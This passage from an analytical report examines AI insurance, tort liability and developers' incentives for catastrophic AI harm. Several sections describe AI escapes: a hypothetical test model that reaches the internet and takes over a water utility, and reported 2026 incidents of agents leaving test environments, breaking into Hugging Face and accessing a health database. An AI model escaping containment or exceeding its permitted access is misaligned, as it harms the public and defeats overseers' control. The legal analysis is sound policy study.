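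*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026) describes an "AI insurance stack", meaning the shared data, safety standards, pricing methods and claims handling that insurers would need before they could cover AI widely. Its forecasts depend strongly on the size of the loss.

| Size of loss | Example | Private cover that Trout and colleagues expect |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of one business, up to the low billions | A coding agent deletes a company's database | Widely available by 2030 if insurers cooperate |
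| Catastrophes below $50 billion | The 2024 CrowdStrike software failure, which cost the United States tens of billions | Limited |
| Catastrophes above $50 billion | The September 2001 attacks, about $150 billion; Covid, about $20 trillion | Virtually none |

The dollar figures for 2001 and Covid are American losses in 2026 prices. The $50 billion threshold is higher than Trout's $20 billion because it applies to an entire event, whose cost would be spread across many companies' policies. Much of that cost would also be uninsured. Insurers paid between $400 million and $1.5 billion for the CrowdStrike failure, a small part of the total loss.

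Many of the people making these forecasts have a stake in the market. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a business built around insuring AI, though it did not fund his 2025 article. His 2026 co-authors include colleagues there, employees of the insurers QBE and Generali and of the broker Aon, and one person each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their commercial interest is a reason to discount the optimistic first row of the table. It is less of a reason to doubt the last row, which describes cover they don't expect to sell, though insurers would gain if governments took on the losses above it.

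### Exclusions, new policies and Anthropic's warning

Most insurers that now carry AI risk took it on without deciding to. As of March 2026, more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents was in older policies that neither included nor excluded AI, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers call this silent cover. They did not price the AI risk, so premiums give policyholders no signal about how much care to take.

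Insurers have begun to remove cover for generative AI. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, has published three exclusions for it. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and advertising and personal injury (a category that includes libel) from a general liability policy. The other two are narrower. By July 2026, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, according to a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, cited in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). It was still unclear how many insurers would put them into contracts, because policies usually change only at renewal. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) treats the trend as a problem for businesses that want to use AI.

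Ordinary policies mostly did not cover the largest harms even before these wordings existed. Trout thinks current policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. An AI-assisted attack that shut down the electricity grid could fall under two of those exclusions. Insurers cannot always rely on them. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, Merck's property insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was a Russian act of war, but New Jersey courts sided with Merck. Insurers have since tightened the wording for attacks by states.

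Some insurers are moving in the other direction and selling policies that name AI as a covered risk. Trout and colleagues describe these policies as early and inconsistent. Demand seems strong. In a survey they cite, more than 90% of business leaders wanted insurance tailored to generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. But Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that begin with a failure at the company supplying the model. A business could then insure against its own agent's mistakes and still have no cover if a shared model failed for all its users at once.

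In the prospectus for its share sale in October 2026, Anthropic warned that after a catastrophic incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity (quoted in Nolan). It added that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so such a warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. But the warning about capacity is consistent with Trout's figures. Anthropic's insurance had already failed to cover all of a much smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic also disclosed that it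 had promised to cover some other parties' losses without any upper limit.

### Whether insurance makes companies more careful

Legal scholars disagree about whether insurance reduces harm when insurers do agree to cover a loss. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers often act like regulators, because an insurer that will pay for accidents wants fewer of them. It can inspect policyholders, charge careless ones more, require a safety practice as a condition of cover, and leave policyholders to pay the first part of any loss. It can also fund research into safer technology.

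Car insurance provides some of the best evidence that insurance can either increase or reduce safety. American insurers founded a research institute that crash-tests cars and publishes the results, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. In a study of drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount, the drivers who signed up were safer to begin with and then became 30% safer. But Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found strong evidence that car insurance also causes moral hazard.

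American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists responded to rising premiums by pooling confidential records of claims, working out what had gone wrong, and publishing better practices. Doctors who adopted these practices paid premiums 15% to 25% lower. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues credit the pooled claims with much of the decline, although monitoring equipment also improved in those years. The method needs a steady supply of accidents to learn from, which AI catastrophes do not provide.

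In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that such successes are typical. They identify competition as one obstacle. If an insurer pays to make its customers safer, a rival that paid nothing can offer those customers a lower premium. An insurer in a competitive market therefore has less reason to fund safety research than its exposure to accidents would suggest.

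Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied similar doubts to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), using cyber insurance as a precedent. Insurers have sold cyber policies for decades but still struggle to tell which companies have good security. They rely on easily checked features such as a company's size and industry. Some have also reduced what they owe without reducing the number of attacks. After a breach, lawyers chosen by the insurer may direct the investigation so that its findings stay confidential, which makes the company harder to sue and stops other companies from learning what happened.

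Trout responds by citing the industry's financial record. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims. Payouts jumped during the pandemic, when criminals exploited the shift to remote work, and then returned to normal. These figures suggest that cyber insurers charge enough overall, partly because their policies exclude the worst scenarios. They are poor evidence that policyholders became harder to hack, and they omit losses such as Merck's $1.4 billion NotPetya claim, which went to property insurers.

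Trout accepts that insurers would find it hard to price differences in AI developers' precautions, but argues that even a crude premium based on the size of a developer's business would make it more expensive to build and release models. That would slow a race he thinks is moving too fast. Such a premium would reduce activity but would not increase care, because a developer that doubled its spending on safety would pay the same as before.

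Insurers can still demand particular precautions without measuring their exact value. Cyber insurers, for example, often refuse to cover a company unless its staff use a second form of identification when they log in. This works when everyone knows which precautions help. But much of the care that AI needs is research, and an insurer can't require a safeguard that nobody has invented.

The liability rule affects what insurers demand of policyholders. Under negligence, an insurer has reason to bring its policyholders up to the accepted standard of care but little reason to raise that standard. Trout thinks a single insurer covering the whole industry might even resist better practices, because if one customer adopted them, the others would be exposed to lawsuits. Under strict liability, the insurer gains from any measure that prevents accidents cheaply.

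The two sides disagree less about insuring catastrophes than about insurance in general. Abraham and Schwarcz agree that specialist insurers can reduce losses, and Trout agrees that policies covering many small risks often don't. Consistent with this, studies of pollution insurance found that cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for rarer disasters, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, tended to make them more careful. An insurer facing one enormous claim has a strong reason to investigate before selling the policy. An insurer that excludes the disaster, as most now do with AI, doesn't have that reason.

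### Deliberate misuse

Insurers have particular trouble with criminals. A terrorist can't insure against the consequences of an attack, so no premium will discourage the attack. A developer might insure itself against being sued for helping the terrorist, but the insurer would have to predict the behaviour of people looking for weaknesses. Past attacks are a poor guide because attackers change their methods once a defence works.

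Insurance can attract crime. A kidnapper may demand more for a victim whose employer has ransom insurance, and a hacker may prefer to extort a company that can afford to pay. This is called third-party moral hazard because the cover changes the behaviour of someone outside the contract. Kidnap insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace for specialist insurance, have kept the problem in check, partly because the market for kidnap cover is small and concentrated, but hackers have been harder to manage.

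Third-party moral hazard is a smaller concern for biological weapons than for extortion, because a terrorist who wants to kill people does not care whether the developer is insured. Displacement is a larger concern, because if an insurer persuades one developer to block dangerous requests, an attacker can turn to a rival's model. The insurer has protected its customer from a lawsuit, but the public may be no safer. Trout and colleagues conclude that insurance cannot replace law enforcement.

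### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The nuclear industry has already faced the problem of a rare accident too large for private insurers to cover. In the 1950s, American electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer enough of it. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Insurers pooled their money to provide $60 million of cover for each plant, and the government promised another $500 million. Operators owed nothing above $560 million.

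Starting in 1975, Congress replaced the government's promise to pay for nuclear accidents with a promise by plant operators to pay for one another's. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adjusts the operators' payments for inflation every five years, most recently in 2023. The private insurance layer rose to its present level in 2024.

| Layer of compensation | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
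| Pooled payments after an accident | Every reactor operator, including those not involved | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion from 95 reactors |
| Harm above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress acts | No fixed sum |

Operators pay their share of the pool in yearly instalments of about $25 million per reactor, so collecting it all would take almost seven years. In a serious accident, they also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if the money runs out, but the law doesn't specify how much there would be or who would pay it. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to 2065.

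The private insurance layer has not kept up with inflation, let alone the possible harm. The $60 million that insurers offered in 1957 would be worth about $700 million today. After the Fukushima accident, Japan's government estimated compensation and decontamination at more than $100 billion, several times the entire American fund.

Within their layer, the insurers seem to have done what Ben-Shahar and Logue would predict. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects each plant, and charges more where it finds problems. Its ratings tend to agree with the government's safety reports. Its prices may also have been more accurate than the official forecasts. A 1981 study calculated that premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a major government report had estimated one in every 20,000. Trout reports that later evidence from actual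 incidents favoured the insurers' figure. But premiums also include charges for uncertainty and capital, so the insurers may have expected fewer accidents than their prices implied.

The pooled layer gives a single operator much less reason to be careful. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that uses up the whole fund. An operator that eliminated the danger at its own reactor would save about $16,600 a year in expected payments to the pool, but it would prevent $1.6 million a year in expected harm, about a hundred times as much. A company with 20 reactors would bear about a fifth of the cost of such an accident, since it pays for each reactor it owns.

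Pooling gives nuclear operators a reason to watch one another, because all of them must pay if any one has an accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up an institute that trains staff, shares incident reports and sends engineers from one company to inspect another. They also formed an insurer, owned by its policyholders, that gives discounts to plants that do well in the inspections. The number of serious incidents then fell sharply.

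Price-Anderson was probably not the main cause of this improvement. Trout and colleagues trace the institute to the operators' discovery that they had large uninsured losses of their own. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, while cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion. The government also tightened its rules and could close a plant that broke them. An AI accident that harmed outsiders might leave the developer's own computers undamaged, and most countries have no regulator that can shut a developer down for unsafe work.

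The limit on what operators owe is also an implicit subsidy, because they don't have to pay for harm above $16.3 billion or buy insurance against it. The subsidy's value is the expected harm above the limit, which depends on how often the worst accidents happen. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) inferred the odds from insurance premiums and put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected the calculation and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of a new plant's electricity.

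Defenders of the Act can also point out that without the limit, an operator would go bankrupt before paying for everything. Few electricity companies could pay $16 billion after losing a reactor, so the pool may deliver more to victims than an unlimited claim against one firm. This is a good argument for pooling the payments but a weaker one for the limit, since the law could keep the pool and still let victims claim the rest from the operator at fault.

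If the Congressional Budget Office is right, the limit barely affects care, because an operator would skip only precautions that prevent less than $600,000 a year in expected harm above the limit. The figure is small because the worst nuclear accidents are extremely unlikely. But in the earlier example of a $10 trillion AI disaster, the expected harm beyond what the trillion-dollar developer could pay was $18 billion for a single model.

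## What the law makes a developer pay for: misuse by others and failures of the model

Victims can collect from a developer or its insurer only if the developer settles or a court orders it to pay. In the United States, that depends mainly on tort law, under which people can sue those who injure them. No American law exempts software from such claims, according to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. A statute called Section 230 protects website owners from claims over what their users post, but it doesn't cover software in general.

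Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The injured person must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty by acting unreasonably, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury is of a kind for which courts award damages. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale and helps lead a project on AI liability at the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law judges often follow. An earlier guide he wrote with two others, RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), covers both large-scale harm caused by models themselves and large-scale harm caused by people using them. The four requirements apply quite differently in the two cases.

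### A stranger uses a model to start an epidemic

Suppose a man with little training in biology gets a model to help him grow and release a virus. The epidemic kills 2,000 people, and their families sue the developer.

People ordinarily owe a duty of care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Courts make exceptions for some ordinary businesses whose customers may do harm. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether a buyer has a valid driving licence. A developer would ask for a similar exception, and the families would cite a 2008 case in which Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Ramakrishnan finds that courts often refuse to make an exception when a criminal has taken something dangerous from the defendant and the resulting harm was severe and easy to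 foresee. The anthrax case doesn't settle whether a developer owes this duty, because selling an attacker a subscription is slightly different from failing to prevent a theft.

The attacker's crime does not automatically excuse the developer either. If the developer's conduct was careless because someone might commit a crime, the criminal's decision to do so is no defence. The developer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, but its own publications might defeat that argument. OpenAI said in February 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one model had reached that point.

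The families must then show that the developer was careless. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, thinks many claims would fail at this step. He argues that a company that does the standard safety training and testing before a release will probably escape liability when a criminal gets around the safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Ramakrishnan believes a jury could find the release itself unreasonable, but he also wants judges to be ready to dismiss weak misuse claims early. In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. If the developer had to pay for that theft, it might stop the model from teaching programming to everyone else. Far fewer people have an innocent need for help growing a dangerous virus, so a jury could more easily conclude that the model should have refused.

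Causation may be the hardest step. The families must show that the attack would probably have failed without the model, and the attacker also had textbooks, search engines and other companies' models. Suppose he had a 6% chance of success without this model and a 10% chance with it. Out of 100 such attackers, ten would succeed with the model's help, and six of those would have succeeded anyway. The chance that the model made the difference in a successful attack is therefore 40%, and a civil court normally requires more than 50%. If *a* is the chance of success without the model and *b* the chance with it, the families need

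(*b* − *a*)/*b* > ½

which means that the model must have more than doubled the attacker's chance.

This all-or-nothing rule makes some developers pay too little and others too much. If a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 6% to 10%, it adds four percentage points of risk, and its developer pays nothing. If it raises the chance from 2% to 10%, it adds eight points, but its developer pays for all ten. The rule also helps victims less as capable models spread. If three rival models would have given the attacker the same help, each developer can say that the attacker would have succeeded without its model.

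Courts have sometimes relaxed the rule when it would have defeated a whole class of deserving claims. Women harmed by the drug DES, which their mothers had taken during pregnancy, often couldn't tell which company had made the pills, so California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from manufacturers according to market share. In a 1998 case over a drug overdose, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan expects similar leniency towards people injured by AI if they have strong evidence of carelessness. In both precedents, though, the injured people had certainly been exposed to the drug in question, whereas the families might not be able to prove that the attacker used the model at all.

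That proof is especially hard to find when a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and remove its safeguards. A company that keeps the weights and sells access over the internet can log what each customer asks, and those logs could become evidence against it. The rule on causation therefore favors the riskier kind of release. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law partly offsets this, because a jury may decide that publishing a dangerous model's weights was itself careless. The developer would answer that open release lets independent researchers study the model and reduces the power of a few large companies.

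Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of one of its open models. He sees no such prospect for less direct harms. If Chinese laboratories learned from Meta's model and caught up, and OpenAI then rushed out a dangerous system to stay ahead, the victims of that system could not sue Meta, even though releasing the weights had increased the danger.

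Even if the families win, the developer may owe much less than the total cost of the epidemic. In some states the jury can assign a percentage of the fault to the attacker, who has no money, and the developer owes only the rest. Restaurant owners who lost a year's income without falling ill would usually recover nothing, because negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses. If such losses made up half of the epidemic's cost and the jury assigned half the fault to the attacker, the developer would owe a quarter of the total.

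### A model escapes from an internal test

Now suppose a laboratory is testing a model that no customer has used. The model gets onto the internet and takes over the controls of a regional water company. Pumps burn out, and untreated water makes thousands of people ill.

The duty of care is easier to establish when the model itself fails than when a criminal misuses it, because the developer's own activity has caused the physical harm. In California, a law passed in 2025 also stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. It is also easier to show what the model did. For example, Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models less than a month after it happened.

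Carelessness is easy to prove if the developer ignored a known precaution, such as cutting a test machine off from the internet. Weil argues that negligence law fails if the developer did everything experts recommended and the model still escaped, because a court can't name a reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken. Courts usually examine only how carefully someone carried out an activity. After a car accident, in Weil's example, a judge asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people.

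Ramakrishnan replies that courts do sometimes treat the activity itself as careless. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers had all said that they took reasonable precautions. A jury might have added punitive damages if they had told it that they released a system they couldn't control.

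Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger where a developer sells a product that it knows it can't control. The water company's case is less certain, because laboratories test models partly to discover unknown dangers, whereas a drug company can be expected to know from trials that its drug is harmful. A jury might accept that running the test was reasonable even though it ended badly, and the water company would then have to pay for its own pumps.

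The water company must also prove that the developer's particular fault caused its damage. If the developer skipped a safety check, the company has to show that the check would have revealed the problem and that the developer would have acted on it. Weil considers this a serious obstacle, because nobody can trace a model's decisions through billions of numbers. Ramakrishnan answers that judges have dealt with similar gaps in proof. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for example, many courts presume that the injured person would have followed a warning.

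Finding an expert witness could be difficult too. Many independent model testers used to work for the large developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to new systems. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a model did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or clearly violated what the public expects of a safe system, the jury could infer negligence from that fact alone. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. Judges already allow this kind of inference for some accidents that rarely happen without negligence, but courts may not extend it to AI.

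Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness, even when the victim didn't buy the product. But it applies only if someone has sold or distributed the product, so it doesn't cover stolen weights or a model still in internal testing. It also may not cover weights that a developer gives away without a commercial motive.

Even when there has been a sale, product rules fit AI awkwardly. In California, a court can ask a jury whether the benefits of a product's design outweigh its risks, considering whether a safer design was feasible. Most of a model's behaviour emerges from training, so engineers do not design it in that sense. Often the complaint is that the company tested the model too little or failed to watch how customers used it. A jury can consider those failings more directly under negligence.

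Whether a victim can sue also depends on the kind of damage. Negligence law covers the water company's broken pumps and its customers' illness. But if a model only copied files or tricked people out of money, its victims might have no claim against a careless developer. Ramakrishnan calls this gap a "remedial black-hole" and suggests that courts fill it by borrowing from other areas of law, such as the federal statute against computer hacking. Until they do, it could be hard to sue over a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, even if it were easy to trace.

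### Whether frontier development is abnormally dangerous

Weil proposes strict liability, which courts already apply to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The category covers uncommon activities that carry a large risk even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Weil argues that it includes creating powerful systems that nobody fully understands.

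The water company would gain most from this change. It would no longer have to name a precaution that the laboratory should have taken, and it would win even if none existed. The families in the epidemic would gain less, because they would still have to prove that they would not have been harmed without the model. They might not benefit at all, because courts have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things and not to those who sell them. In a 1985 case against a gun maker, Oregon's Supreme Court said that the danger must lie in the activity itself and not in someone's misuse of the product.

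One objection is that AI may soon be too common to count as abnormally dangerous. The American Law Institute's current summary of the law excludes activities in common use from that category, and Ramakrishnan expects many more companies to develop models with highly dangerous abilities. The objection is stronger for using AI than for building it. More than a billion people use AI, but only a small number of companies train the most powerful models, just as few firms blast rock for the roads that everyone drives on.

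Deciding which models the rule should cover is also hard. One model can spot mistakes in simple code, another can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and a third can attack a power grid by itself. Ramakrishnan sees no sharp line between them. To draw one, a judge would have to weigh how much danger each ability creates against the reasons for offering it, which is roughly what a jury does under negligence.

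Ramakrishnan's main objection concerns benefits that the developer doesn't collect. Suppose a developer is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If it must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it will refuse too many people who have good reasons for asking. Ramakrishnan argues that Weil's proposed subsidies would not solve this, because even a heavily subsidised developer would save money by refusing those questions. A subsidy that solved the problem would have to reward particular kinds of answers, and he doubts that any government could run such a scheme.

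This is a good argument against strict liability for misuse, where the same ability can help both patients and poisoners. It is much weaker against strict liability for escapes, because the public may benefit from a laboratory's tests but not from a model's escape. A laboratory that had to pay for every escape would have reason to spend more on containment, though it might also run fewer tests and so learn less about its models.

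Any form of liability can discourage a company from looking for danger. An internal report showing that a model is harmful can help a victim prove causation, and can also justify punitive damages if the company knew about the danger. Strict liability makes this problem worse in one way, because a plaintiff then needs little more than evidence that the model caused harm. Under negligence, a developer can at least present a thorough investigation as proof of care. Ramakrishnan does not think any liability rule removes the problem. In 2024 he called tort law the best way to regulate AI, but he now considers it urgent for regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before harm occurs, because dangerous abilities have begun to appear.

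### Lawsuits over chatbots

The first large group of injury suits against developers of these models concerns suicides and killings that followed conversations with chatbots. These suits fall between misuse and model failure, because the model itself allegedly failed, but the harm came through what a user then did.

| Suit | Allegation | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Florida | A chatbot contributed to a teenager's suicide | Judge refused to dismiss it in 2025; settlement reported in January 2026, along with four related cases |
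| *Raine v. OpenAI*, California | ChatGPT encouraged a teenager's suicide | Filed in August 2025; OpenAI answered in November 2025 |
| Seven further suits against OpenAI, California | Harm to users, including suicides | Filed on 6 November 2025 |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation*, California | ChatGPT supported a man's delusion that his mother was plotting to kill him, and he killed her | Filed in December 2025 |

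The judge in *Garcia* allowed the mother's negligence claim to continue and treated the chatbot as a product, so the mother could also argue that it was defective. The refusal to dismiss meant only that her case could succeed if the facts were as she described them, and the parties settled before a jury could decide whether they were. Other courts are free to disagree with the ruling, and courts have already split over whether social media platforms are products.

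The suits against OpenAI mainly allege carelessness. The Raine family alleges that Sam Altman moved up the release of the model GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, and that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the teenager had already been mentally ill. The second point is an argument about causation, that the harm might have happened anyway, and a developer would make a similar argument after an epidemic.

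A victory for these families would settle little about the larger disasters. If courts agree that a chatbot is a product, people injured by a model on sale will find it easier to sue. But the water company would still face the problem that the laboratory had not sold anything, and the epidemic's victims would still have to show that the attacker could not have carried out the attack without the model.

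### A suit to stop development before the harm

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, rather than award compensation (Swenson (2026), *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. The practices it challenges include developing superintelligence and having AI systems improve themselves (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*).

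The July escape is central to the groups' case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents got out of OpenAI's test environments and that the company took days to notice. It also lists other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on these allegations and no defendant had filed a response.

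Unlike damages, an order to stop works before anyone is hurt and doesn't depend on how much money the developer has. It could therefore apply even to a danger of human extinction, after which nobody could sue. But the groups face difficulties that an injured family would not. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must show that they have themselves lost money or property because of the practice. The groups must also persuade a single state judge to halt an industry that Congress has so far chosen not to regulate. Even if they succeeded, the order would restrict developers' activity without making them pay for any harm.

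### What the statutes add

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the largest developers. Both explicitly cover catastrophes in which a model helps someone with weapons of mass destruction or commits serious crimes without human direction. The epidemic and the water company's disaster could each qualify, but the fines are small compared with the harms.

| Law | Size of harm it describes | Maximum fine |
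|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As first passed, at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The fines punish a developer for breaking rules on safety plans and incident reports, not for causing the catastrophe. OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Neither law gives victims of a catastrophe a new right to damages. The laws may help them indirectly, because a family could show a jury the safety plan that a developer published and then ignored.

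Lawmakers have been more willing to let people sue over companion chatbots. California gave some injured users that right in 2025. A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability. But a 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would reportedly limit developers' liability for mass harm, and OpenAI reportedly supported it. Such a limit would remove the threat of damages for the largest harms, where tort law is already weakest.

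In a 2024 letter about an earlier California bill, Anthropic accepted that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe, even one that someone else helped cause, if its safety plan fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to the catastrophe. Weil objects that best practice may not be good enough. Under this standard, a developer that followed every accepted procedure before its model wrecked the water company would owe nothing.

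Some critics think states should not impose AI liability rules for now. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, has argued that differing state rules would slow innovation and hurt smaller developers, and that it is too early to rely on tort law while standards for AI are still forming (Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*). But a national pause on state rules would leave victims with little other recourse, because Congress has not created a replacement.

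The European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove that a developer's fault had caused an injury, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require proof of carelessness. If the technology is so complex that a victim would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a court can presume one.

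The directive would still leave much of the harm in both cases uncompensated. It covers death, injury and damage to private property, so the residents who drank the water might have a claim, but the water company could not recover the cost of its pumps. Even the residents would have trouble claiming if the laboratory had never put the model on the market or into service. After an epidemic, victims would have to show that the model was defective, and a developer could say that it had worked as intended and that a criminal had misused it.

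### How far the difference extends

American tort law makes it easier to hold a developer liable for a model that escapes than for one that someone misuses. The water company can identify who caused its loss and mainly needs to prove carelessness, while the families must also deal with the attacker's crime and the other help he had. The water company's advantage would be smaller if the escaped model did no physical damage, and it could disappear if the laboratory had followed every known precaution.

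Suppose victims have a 60% chance of winning full damages after an escape and a 20% chance after misuse. Both figures are invented, but the doctrine does imply that victims are more likely to win after an escape. If the developer is worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, it can expect to pay the following share of the harm.

| Size of harm | Escape | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
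| $20 billion | 60% | 20% |
| $1.75 trillion | 60% | 20% |
| $17.5 trillion | 6% | 2% |
| $100 trillion | about 1% | about 0.4% |
| Any size, if courts no longer function | 0% | 0% |

If the harm is no greater than the developer's full value, the share it expects to pay depends on how the law treats escape and misuse. As the harm grows beyond that value, the share shrinks towards zero in both cases. The legal difference can still affect how much the developer spends on prevention. On the curve in the earlier worked example, this developer would spend about $4.7 billion to prevent an escape and $2.5 billion to prevent misuse, however far the possible harm exceeded its value. The legal difference disappears completely only if a disaster leaves no court to hear the case.

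## What developers and their investors lose in a catastrophe

Neither courts nor insurers could charge a developer for human extinction, but its leaders, staff and investors would die along with everyone else. Shared fate is their exposure to the disaster itself. Their shared-fate stake, which measures this exposure, is what they would still lose if nobody sued the company, no customer left, and the people who run it cared only about themselves.

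Suppose a model shuts down the computers of every hospital in a city. The damages the developer owes to patients are liability. If other customers cancel their contracts, the future profit the company loses is a reputational loss. If the chief executive is distressed about the patients, that is altruism. Shared fate applies only if somebody at the company was in one of the hospitals. A leader's fear for their own children also counts as altruism under this definition, although it is probably more dependable than concern for strangers.

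People who expect to die in a disaster don't need a court to make them careful. They have this reason for care even if nobody could prove what caused the harm, and however much money the company has. Owners can protect their savings from a lawsuit by moving a dangerous project into a thinly funded subsidiary, but that won't protect their lives. They can't insure themselves against extinction either, since nobody would be left to receive the payout. A model that escapes from an internal test also threatens its makers as much as one already on sale.

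Some people who work at AI developers say they believe the danger is real. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, publicly agreed with him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, according to Fortune (2026), and he put the chance above 10% within a decade. Weil doubts that fear for their own lives would make people give enough weight to the loss of eight billion. Putting a money value on one life and on eight billion shows roughly how large the gap is.

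### What a leader's own life is worth

Economists infer the value people place on their lives from the small risks they accept. Suppose 10,000 workers each take an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death for an extra $1,000 in pay. Together they receive an extra $10 million, and on average one more of them dies. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money for small risks, and does not imply that any of the workers would agree to die for $10 million.

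Rich people usually pay more to avoid the same risk. Suppose the leader of an AI company values their own life at $1 billion, and the world's 8.2 billion people value theirs at $1 million each on average. That average is lower than the American figure because most of the world is poorer. All these lives together come to about $8,200 trillion. A precaution that lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is then worth

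0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million

to the leader, and

0.001 × $8,200 trillion = $8.2 trillion

to everyone. The leader bears about one part in 8.2 million of the expected harm.

A value of $1 billion may be too low for some leaders' lives. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had spent $2.75 million in a year on guarding its chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the guards lowered his chance of dying that year by 0.3 percentage points, the spending implies that his life was valued at roughly $1 billion. If they lowered his chance of dying by a tenth as much, the implied value is roughly $9 billion, though some of that would be his value to the company. Even at $9 billion, a leader would bear about one part in 900,000 of the harm from extinction.

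Other people at the company would die too. If 5,000 employees each value their lives at $10 million, together they have $50 billion at stake, and the same precaution is worth $50 million to them. That is still only about 0.0006% of the precaution's value to the world, and the employees' stake affects the decision only if managers listen to them.

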